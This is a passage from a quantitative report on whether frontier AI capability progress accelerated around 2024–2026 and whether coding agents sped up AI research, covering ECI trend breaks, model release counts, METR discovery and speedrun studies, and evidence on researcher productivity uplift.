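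AIC was 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the broken one, a difference of 5.2. AIC adds 2 for each extra parameter and the broken line has two more, so the improvement in fit before the penalty is 9.2. In Andrews's tables, which apply when the break date is found by searching the data, that is above the 5 percent critical value of 8.7 and below the 1 percent value of 12.2. If the date had been fixed in advance, 9.2 would have been well above the 1 percent value of 6.6. The tables assume large samples without trends, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests decent but not overwhelming evidence of a break.

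Epoch found a similar acceleration at a different date in METR's time horizons, whose growth sped up by 40 percent around October 2024. If the doubling time was seven months before, a speed-up of that size would cut it to five. Two measures that accelerate in the same year are more convincing than one, but these partly test the same models, so they aren't independent.

In the ECI estimate, the slope before the break is less well supported than the slope after it. Most of the records before the break fall between December 2021 and March 2022, and only GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) come later. The oldest models also had few benchmark results. The interval around Megatron-Turing NLG's score, for example, runs from 94 to 127. Epoch advises caution with scores from before 2023, but reports that leaving those models out doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

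### Eight curves and a forecasting contest

The first analysis compared a broken line only with a straight one. A smooth upward curve could also beat a straight line, and it would have no break date at all. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, the April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore compared eight shapes:

| Curve | Formula for the score at time t | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant progress |
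| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one breakpoint | BIC decides whether there is a break |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + s)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
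| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | The rate grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(T − t) | The score becomes infinite at date T |

Epoch fitted them to four measures. The first two were ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, including the very hard FrontierMath problems. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code to classify data.

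For the mathematics index, Epoch had to put easy and hard questions on a common scale. It modelled the chance that model i answers question j correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. As with ECI, Epoch estimated ability and difficulty together, then tracked θ over time. The WeirdML index uses a version of the same statistical model that allows for lucky guesses.

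The comparison itself was a forecasting contest. A flexible curve can follow past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch judged each curve on data it had not seen. For ECI, the procedure ran as follows:

1. Fit all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024.
2. Use each curve to predict the scores of models released in the following six months.
3. Calculate the typical size of the misses, as the square root of the average squared error.
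4. Add the next model to the fitting data and repeat, until the data run out.
5. Average the errors for each curve and compare.

Epoch calls this expanding-window cross-validation. It also calculated errors for the next release alone and for horizons of three, nine and twelve months, but it chose six months as the main test in advance so that it couldn't later pick the horizon with the most flattering result. It repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data, including one that counted only record-setting models and another that connected records with a line so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held for all four.

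With so few models, a single odd score could determine which curve ranked first. Epoch checked for this by dropping one observation at a time, or a continuous tenth of the data when it used daily values, and ranking the curves again. Epoch counted any curve that beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5 percent of these trials among the best performers. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

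ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, the best curve had one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

For any one measure, though, several of the other accelerating curves did about as well. If a smooth curve predicts the scores as well as two lines do, an event study can't use the scores alone to show that something happened on a particular date. The analyst has to get the date from outside the scores, by labelling some models as "reasoning models". None of the eight curves divided models by how much their developers used coding agents, so the comparison could not have supported agents as an explanation, whatever the scores were.

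WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on the test's format, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break.

If agents made researchers faster at everything, most abilities would probably improve faster. WeirdML V2, the exception, is a programming test, so if progress on it really didn't speed up, the acceleration didn't extend even to all kinds of programming. That would fit training aimed at particular kinds of task better than a general speed-up of research. But a developer could also direct the extra research speed at those tasks, so the pattern doesn't rule out agents as a cause.

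### The trend up to November 2026

Epoch AI updated the ECI trend in September 2026, using 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The ratio of the unrounded slopes is about 2.2, up from 1.85 in the first analysis. Much of the increase comes from a change in the baseline, which now begins with GPT-4 in March 2023 and omits the steep gains of 2022.

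The update also casts doubt on April 2024 as the date of the break. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6, so the trend jumps by almost 5 points as well as changing slope. The first analysis required its two segments to meet, so it could only approximate a jump by starting the steeper segment earlier. If extended backwards, the two lines cross (137.3 − 132.6) / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A jump in September could therefore appear as a bend in the spring.

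The scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro are further evidence that autumn 2024 is probably a better date for the public break than April. The first dataset gives the model 132.3 points and a date of 24 May 2024. The newer one separates two versions, with 127.2 points for the May release and 132.7 for one in late September. If the first dataset attached the later version's score to the earlier date, it made the frontier appear to rise four months too soon.

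Since then the record has risen at a nearly constant rate, by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The adoption figures show that developers used agents much more in the second period, yet the rate barely changed. This is evidence against a large effect of agents by mid-2026, although a long lead time could have hidden the effect, or agents could have offset a slowdown in another source of progress.

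In spring 2026, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Claude Mythos Preview marked a new acceleration. Outside estimates put the model at about 161 on the public index, close to the existing trend, while Anthropic's internal index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run, and noted that one model should barely change estimates of a trend.

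The November 2026 scores are harder to dismiss. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous record of 169 by GPT-6 Astra. Six days later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. The September trend line predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent range for a new record of roughly 164 to 174. Both new models are at the upper edge of that range.

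The autumn's gain might be the beginning of a second break. Two developers reached the same level almost together, which makes a quirk of one company's model a less likely explanation. But at the start of September the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, almost 3 points below the trend line, so part of the gain was catching up. Two models released at about the same time also show the level reached but not the rate of improvement.

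Standard tests can't yet settle whether there was a recent break. Hansen warns that searches for a break have little power near the end of a series, and the usual rule excludes the last 15 percent of the sample. In a series of evenly spaced scores from March 2023 to November 2026, that would exclude any break after April 2026. An analyst who had named a date in advance could test it now, though with very few scores after it. An analyst who hadn't would need several more releases.

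### Why capability scores are a blunt instrument

The frontier gains a data point only when a model beats all earlier ones, which happened 13 times in the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026. Each score is also an estimate, and Epoch's 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The frontier would have gained 11 points a year since GPT-5 if the true score were at the bottom of that range, and 19 if it were at the top. The rate of progress could therefore have risen or fallen by a quarter between 2025 and 2026, even though it appears steady.

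Epoch's scores are least precise for the newest models, which matter most to a study of agents. The interval for o1, from December 2024, is under 3 points wide, while those for the leading models of spring 2026 are about 6. One reason is that the newer models are further from GPT-5, whose score Epoch fixes at exactly 150. Another is saturation. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it can no longer measure the differences between them, and only the few hardest tests still can.

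The time horizon has reached the same ceiling. In the data that Epoch used for its first analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, a range of three and a half doublings. Todd estimated a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but the longest task in METR's set took 30 hours, and estimates beyond that length depend on extrapolation. If the test runs out of hard tasks while models keep improving, a real acceleration can look like steady progress or even a slowdown.

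The available benchmarks also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This makes both subjects easy to test and to train on. Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on these subjects, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that cannot be checked automatically. The index could therefore overstate how much overall progress has sped up.

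The public frontier covers the whole industry, which also makes it a poor match for a study of particular companies. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 reasoning records up to June 2026, Google DeepMind set two and Anthropic set one, but Anthropic has published the clearest dates for early adoption. Matching those dates to the industry frontier would mostly compare Anthropic's working habits with other companies' models. A separate series for each developer would avoid this but have even fewer points.

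### The break came before the agents

Epoch's 90 percent interval for the ECI break ends in August 2024, before Claude Code existed even as a prototype and almost a year before half of OpenAI's technical staff were using Codex. On this estimate, the break came too early for the adoption of these tools to have caused it, even without allowing for the time it takes to develop and release a model.

Wide use of coding agents did not produce the public break, even if the later date, autumn 2024, is right. That date overlaps with the first weeks of Claude Code, but the models that raised the frontier then were o1-mini and o1, which OpenAI made months before it released Codex. Epoch attributes the break to the shift to reasoning models and the changes in training that came with it.

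AI was already helping researchers before agents arrived. By mid-2024, Google's engineers were using autocomplete heavily, and Anthropic's staff were using Claude, mostly as a chat assistant. The 2024 acceleration may have been an early effect of these tools, and agents may have only continued it.

Code completion and chat assistants arrived early enough to have contributed to the 2024 break, but there is little evidence that they did. To affect models released that year, they must have helped researchers earlier, when chat assistants were weaker and fewer people used them. Anthropic's count of merged code per engineer stayed flat until agents could run code. Researchers may have gained in ways this count would miss, such as faster debugging or quicker answers to technical questions. But code completion and chat spread gradually, so their effect should also be gradual, and the jump that came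 with reasoning models would still need another explanation.

If autocomplete and chat had already sped up research before 2024, the slope before agents already includes some of the effect of AI. A study of coding agents could then measure only what agents added to those earlier tools, and a small result would not mean that AI tools as a whole had made little difference.

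## Release counts and other measures of output

If coding agents make research faster, developers might release better models and release them more often. Launch dates are public and mostly exact, so they are easier to work with than test scores. But whether releases appear to have sped up depends heavily on which launches an analyst counts.

### Main releases since 2023

The table below counts a model if it is general-purpose, has a new version name, is at the top of its developer's public range at launch, and is open to any paying customer. The date is the first day of public access, including preview access. This rule leaves out refreshed versions of existing models, small models such as Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash, specialised models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, and models that only approved organisations can use. Epoch AI uses a similar rule, "mainline numbered releases", for one version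 of its data.

Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, OpenAI's *Changelog* and Google's log for its Gemini models. Dates before June 2026 for OpenAI and before June 2024 for Anthropic come from Epoch AI, except that the table uses the launch dates of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch lists under the dates of particular model versions.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
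|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (9 Apr) |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
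| 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (5–17 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 (3 Sep–23 Nov) |

The latest entries for OpenAI and Google are less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra is not in OpenAI's log up to 5 November, but Epoch had scored it by 17 November. Gemini 4 is not in Google's log up to 3 September, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* mention a Gemini 4 model on 23 November. The next table gives the median gap in days, counting each gap in the year it ended. It is based on the assumption that Gemini 4 was Google's first new top model since February.

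| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 133 | 237 | – |
| 2024 | 106 | 156 | 118 |
| 2025 | 75 | 98 | 238 |
| 2026 | 70 | 63–75 | 145–185 |

By this count, Anthropic and OpenAI released models more often after their staff adopted agents, and Google did not. The early medians are each based on only one or two gaps between releases. Agents also explain the timing of the increase poorly. The three developers together made 5 main releases in 2023, 5 in 2024, 13 in 2025 and 13 in 2026 up to late November. Nearly all of the increase came in 2025, while the heaviest use of agents came in 2026. OpenAI made two of its five 2025 releases before half of its technical staff were using Codex.

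### How the counting rule changes the answer

Anthropic's launch count depends heavily on which models are included. Each row of the table below adds more models to the row above it, and models launched on the same day count as one launch.

| Anthropic launches counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole version numbers only (Claude 3, 4, 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All main releases | 2 | 5 | 6 |
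| Adding refreshed and mid-range models | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Adding small models | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Adding restricted models | 5 | 6 | 13 |

From 2025 to 2026, the pace of releases stayed the same, rose slightly or more than doubled, depending on the row. On the widest count, the median gap between releases fell from 65 days to 21. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic splitting its range into more tiers. Once Fable existed, Opus 5 was no longer Anthropic's top public model, so the main count omits it even though it scored almost as high as Fable 5.

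Including small models reverses the result for Google. Google released Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash between 19 May and 2 September 2026, at gaps of 63, 23 and 20 days. Excluding them as "small" is hard to defend on performance, because Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher on the ECI (157.1) than Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.6).

OpenAI's increase is proportionally smaller under a wider count. Its main releases rose from 2 in 2024 to 5 in 2026. With refreshed, mid-range and small models included, its launch dates rose from 8 to 11, because it had refreshed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o several times in 2024. Even the wider count leaves out some changes, such as the three times OpenAI replaced the model behind its "chat-latest" name between June and October 2026 without giving it a new version number.

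### Why launches are a poor measure of research speed

Companies choose version names partly for marketing, and the names are a poor guide to gains in ability. In October 2024 Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, and it scored 4.3 points higher than the first. OpenAI's o1 gained almost 7 points between its September preview and the December version. GPT-5.1 had a new number but scored 149.6, slightly below GPT-5's 150.

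Competition probably affects launch dates as well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the ECI record from OpenAI on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 23 days later. That was 28 days after GPT-5.1, the shortest gap in OpenAI's main series. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra on three consecutive days. The companies probably had models nearly ready and were watching each other, though the timing could be chance.

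Safety reviews mostly delay releases. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that its hacking ability could reach the company's "critical" threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to invited organisations from 7 April 2026. Nine weeks later it launched Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class "made safe for general use". Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8, but that gap doesn't show how long Anthropic took to develop it.

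A developer could release fewer models even though its research has sped up, if stronger models need longer reviews. It could also release more models without any speedup by selling each improvement separately.

### Taking the release schedule out of the trend

More frequent releases can also distort a capability trend. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by a steady 12 points a year. In the first year, the developer releases a model scoring 100 at the start and one scoring 106 six months later. In the second year, it releases a model every month, starting with one that scores 112 at the beginning of the year, and each scores one point higher than the last.

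The number of releases per year rises from 2 to 12. If the analyst carries each score forward until the next release, which Epoch calls the "daily max" series, the public record averages 103 in the first year and 117.5 in the second. This is an apparent gain of 14.5 points, but the real gain was 12. The extra 2.5 points appear because the public model is less out of date when the gaps between releases are shorter.

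Epoch's "daily interpolated" series instead has a value for every day, taken from straight lines drawn between successive record scores. In the example, every daily value falls on the true line, and the yearly averages are 106 and 118, a gain of 12. Daily values also give each month the same weight in a fitted trend, regardless of how many models came out that month.

The table below applies this method to each developer's best ECI score, using every model with a score. For 2026, it uses Claude Fable 5.2's November score of 174, which GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched.

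| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, main releases | 2 | 5 | 6 so far |
| Anthropic, ECI points gained | 14 | 14 | 25 |
| OpenAI, main releases | 2 | 5 | 5 so far |
| OpenAI, ECI points gained | 16 | 12 | 21 |

Release counts and rates of improvement changed almost independently. Both companies released far more models in 2025 than in 2024, but Anthropic's rate of improvement stayed the same and OpenAI's fell. In 2026 the release counts hardly changed while the rates rose sharply, so an analyst who relied on release counts would date the acceleration a year too early.

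The 2026 rates are more interesting for a study of agents than the counts, but they depend heavily on the latest scores, which are uncertain by several points. Anthropic's rate also includes its move to Fable, a class of model that launched at twice the price of Opus. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, which cost the same, the rate was about 17 points a year, still faster than in 2025 but by a much smaller margin.

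Interpolation can make a break appear too early in an event study. It spreads each new model's gain back over the months since the previous record, so a faster slope starts to show at the previous release. If the two releases are eight months apart, the break could appear eight months early. Interpolation also can't correct for models that a company finishes and holds back.

### Public discoveries

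In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted public records of software vulnerabilities, mathematical results and improvements to algorithms, and looked for changes in slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush describe their observations as loose.

Vulnerability reports rose most clearly:

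| Source | All of 2025 | 2026 | Share of 2026 reports marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3% |

Reports do not directly measure damage prevented. Growth was generally slower for more severe flaws, and much slower for flaws that attackers are known to have used. Some of the rise may also come from higher spending on the search for flaws. Still, the increase is too large and widespread to be an accident of one project's records.

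In mathematics, Cunningham and Rush found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Submissions of combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but not every paper contains a discovery. Solutions to the problems posed by Paul Erdős also increased, though the list's curator warns that the dates on it don't show when the problems were solved. By August, AI had helped to settle three questions on older, well-known lists, but such problems are solved too rarely for a count to be a good measure of the rate of progress.

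METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the kind of output closest to the work that improves AI models. It followed seven series, including the speed of optimisation software, file compression and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in that rate. Only two of the seven series, both contests to train small neural networks quickly, included records set with the help of language models.

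This is evidence against a large general speed-up in public algorithm research. AI developers have good reason to keep such discoveries to themselves, though METR cites some they have announced. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up one operation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made text generation over 15 percent more efficient. Outsiders may also have weaker tools for this work, since Anthropic limits how much the public Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models. The vulnerability figures show that AI can raise the rate of discovery in a field where people use it heavily, but not that research inside Anthropic or OpenAI has sped up by a similar amount.

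### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, one of the two training contests, has a detailed public history. Contestants race to train a small language model, originally with 124 million parameters, to a fixed accuracy in predicting text, using eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies each record by how original the idea was and where it came from.

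Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a training schedule, made the speedrun about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas made it about 1.5 times faster again. The best known of these is Muon, a new method for updating a model during training. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted it, so at least some speedrun ideas matter to real model development.

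Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a human. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but typical recent human entries are similar, so these four cases don't show that agents have worse ideas. One of the systems found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

The credits don't show how much agents contributed overall. All four systems were built specifically for AI research, and a contestant who used Claude Code could still submit a record under their own name alone. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and has been regular since September. Cunningham and Rush say uncredited AI use could conceivably explain this pattern. The history also doesn't record failed attempts, how closely people directed the agents, or how much computing power they used.

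In July 2026, METR (2026) ran agents on the contest, starting from a recent record. It estimated very roughly that a 1 percent improvement by humans costs $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates. It then estimated the budget above which a person would achieve more than an agent for the same money. This budget was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 because their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but their budget was at most about $3,000, which would pay for a human improvement of little more than 1 percent.

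The result shows that agents improved quickly within a year but, working alone, still added little to a heavily optimised program. METR didn't test agents working with researchers who choose the problem and discard bad results, which is mostly how they work inside a developer. Developers also have stronger unreleased models and far more computing power. But the speedrun is unusually easy for an agent because it gives a clear score within minutes. An idea for a frontier model may need millions of dollars of training before anyone knows whether it works.

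## How soon and how large a break should be

To test the third premise, an analyst needs to estimate the delay between adoption and a break, and should work out in advance how large a break to expect. If agents could have sped up progress only slightly by 2025, a study that found no break would be almost no evidence against such an effect.

### From a better tool to a better model

A coding agent improves the next model only through a series of steps. Researchers have to learn to use the agent, find an improvement sooner than they otherwise would have, and check it in small experiments before it goes into a full training run. In pretraining, which usually takes weeks or months, the model learns from large amounts of text and code. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools, largely by rewarding successful attempts. The developer then tests the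 model and usually gives it to its own staff before releasing it.

Learning to use a coding agent can be slow even when people adopt it quickly. At Anthropic, Claude wrote only a few percent of the merged code three months after half the engineers had adopted Claude Code.

Developers rarely publish how long the later steps take, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts that model's pretraining at less than two months. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023) gives August 2022 as the end of training, and the model was released on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. A two-month pretraining run followed by a wait like GPT-4's would take nine months. Finding and checking the improvement would add to that, so a total of a year is plausible.

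Less is documented about recent models. In a July 2026 analysis, Thomas Kwa of METR links Claude Mythos Preview to a jump in Anthropic's code output in the first quarter of 2026, so staff probably had the model at least some weeks before its April release. The length of its training run is not public. Ryan Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) assumes three months to estimate how much computing power the run needed.

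Post-training gains should appear sooner than pretraining gains. A better pretraining method has to be ready before the run starts, and its gains appear only after the run and all later stages are finished, while a better post-training method can be applied to an existing base model. OpenAI's o1 gained almost 7 ECI points in the three months between its preview and its full release, probably in large part from further post-training. The total delay could therefore be about four months if researchers learn quickly and the improvement comes late in the process.

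dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, guesses that gains in pretraining take three to six months longer to show. The comment also points out that outside companies supply some of the training tasks, so it matters when they get the better agents too. Neither the relative importance of the two kinds of training nor the suppliers' adoption dates are public.

The delay also means that if agents caused a break, they were earlier agents than the ones in use when it appears. Anthropic argued in the system card for Mythos Preview that even if AI had caused the recent change of slope, an earlier model would have been responsible. Greenblatt replies in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) that this is not reassuring, because if weaker agents had already sped up research that much, stronger ones should speed it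 up more.

### Spreading the delay over many months

Since some improvements take four months to reach a released model and others take a year, a single lead time L is too simple. The analyst can instead make today's rate of progress depend on a weighted sum of past doses:

rate(t) = b + k·[w0·D(t) + w1·D(t − 1) + w2·D(t − 2) + …]

As before, b is the rate without agents, k is the extra rate at full dose, and D is the dose in each month. The weight w4, for example, is the share of the eventual effect that arrives with a four-month delay. The weights add up to 1. If all the weight is on one month, the equation is the same as the earlier one with a fixed delay.

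Suppose b is 15 points a year and k is 5. Post-training accounts for 40 percent of the effect and takes four months, while pretraining accounts for 60 percent and takes ten. A developer goes from no use to half dose in November 2024 and to full dose in May 2025. In March 2025, the rate rises to 15 + 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 16. In September 2025, the pretraining gains from the first step and the post-training gains from the second arrive together, and the rate rises to 15 + 5 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 18.5. It reaches 20 in March 2026, when the pretraining gains from the second step arrive.

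Two abrupt changes in the dose produce a slope that steepens for a year. With real weights spread over many months, even these steps would blur into a curve. An analyst who fits one sharp break to that curve will find a date somewhere in the middle, when nothing in particular happened at the company.

A year of monthly weights adds a dozen parameters, too many to estimate from so few models. The weights would have to come from internal records of when improvements entered each training run.

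### A window fourteen months wide

Without such records, the analyst can only give a range of dates for the break. Suppose that adoption at Anthropic happened between November 2024, when half of the engineers took up Claude Code, and May 2025, when the tool became generally available. If the break follows adoption by 4 to 12 months, it could come as early as March 2025 (4 months after November 2024) or as late as May 2026 (12 months after May 2025).

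The window from March 2025 to May 2026 excludes the 2024 break, on either of its possible dates, but very little that came later. It covers more than half of the time between the first reasoning models in September 2024 and November 2026, so a break placed at random in that period would probably fall inside it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made 36 main releases from 2023 to late November 2026, 16 of them in the window. A new training method or a large new data centre in those months could produce a break that fits the window just as well as one caused by coding agents.

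Defining the event as heavy use by researchers extends the window further. At OpenAI, the median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Counting 4 to 12 months from January 2026 gives a window from May 2026 to January 2027. An analyst free to choose either definition could accept a break in any month from March 2025 to January 2027, which is too wide a range for a meaningful test.

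The choice of delay also changes the estimated slope, though perhaps not by much. dprkay had an AI model redraw the chart of Anthropic's AECI scores in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). When the scores jumped at Mythos Preview and the new slope began there, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later raised the ratio to 1.69. The difference is negligible given the large error bars on the scores, which dprkay stresses. The harder problem is that both versions fit, so the analyst cannot determine the right delay from the scores.

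### What an uplift of 2 could mean

The expected size of the break depends on labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of a researcher or engineer. People use "uplift" for different quantities. Greenblatt separates "serial" uplift, in which everyone does everything faster, from "parallel" uplift, in which the company has more people of the same kind. A serial uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as doubling each person's speed at thinking, writing, coding and meetings. This is more useful than doubling the headcount, because people working in parallel have to coordinate and some steps have to happen in order.

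A third quantity is how much longer this week's work would have taken without AI. People tend to estimate this when asked how much AI helps them, and it can greatly overstate how much more they achieve. Suppose an engineer spends 39 hours on ordinary work without AI and one hour using an agent to build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 59 hours instead of 40, an apparent uplift of almost 1.5. But if the dashboard was hardly worth having, the engineer achieved about as much as in a week without AI.

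### Evidence on uplift

The best-designed evidence comes from almost exactly the period in which Anthropic adopted Claude Code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in projects they had worked on for a mean of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor that includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

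Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, so the programmers worked at 0.84 times their normal speed (1/1.19). They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

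AI researchers probably did better with the same tools than the programmers in the trial. The trial's projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The programmers already knew the projects very well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Greenblatt notes that experiments at AI developers usually take place in smaller, self-contained projects, where sloppy code does less harm. So the trial doesn't show that agents slowed Anthropic down, though it shows that users' enthusiasm in early 2025 is poor evidence of a gain.

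By late 2025 the results had improved. In a follow-up trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for returning programmers and by 4 percent for new recruits. The confidence intervals run from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase for the first group, and from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase for the second. The true gain could be larger, because programmers left out some tasks that suit AI.

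Surveys give higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics, how much more value they produced with AI. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The median for speed was 3 times. Looking back, respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026.

This was a convenience sample, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how badly people misjudged the effect in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see the finished work, it was confident that the person was exaggerating.

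The survey's remembered figure of 1.3 for March 2025 is especially suspect. The programmers in the trial believed that AI had cut their task time by 20 percent, but measured times showed that they had slowed down. The cut they believed in would be a speed-up of 1.25 (1/0.8), which is very close to the survey's figure.

Another METR study used records of the work itself to try to avoid relying on self-reports. METR collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, since people give agents the tasks that suit them and sometimes do work they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who works 4 times as fast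 for half of the working day and at normal speed for the other half gets only 2.5 times as much done overall.

The figures from inside Anthropic are higher, but they are also self-reports. According to Todd, the median staff estimate of the gain from Claude Opus 4.6 was 2 times in February 2026, and the average estimate for Mythos Preview was 4 times. The Opus 4.6 survey had fewer than 20 respondents, and the Mythos figure came from a Slack poll of about 130. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, criticised the size, wording and framing of its staff survey, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

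Greenblatt guesses that the serial uplift in engineering at the leading developers was about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by April. After the Mythos announcement, he put the figure for all of Anthropic's technical work at roughly 1.55, with low confidence. If his estimate for the start of 2026 is right, engineering uplift was presumably below 1.4 in spring 2025, when agents were weaker and fewer people used them.

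### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

Kwa takes a different approach and starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor merged 8 times as much code as before. If M is the multiple of code output and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, a standard economic model of production, known as Cobb–Douglas, gives

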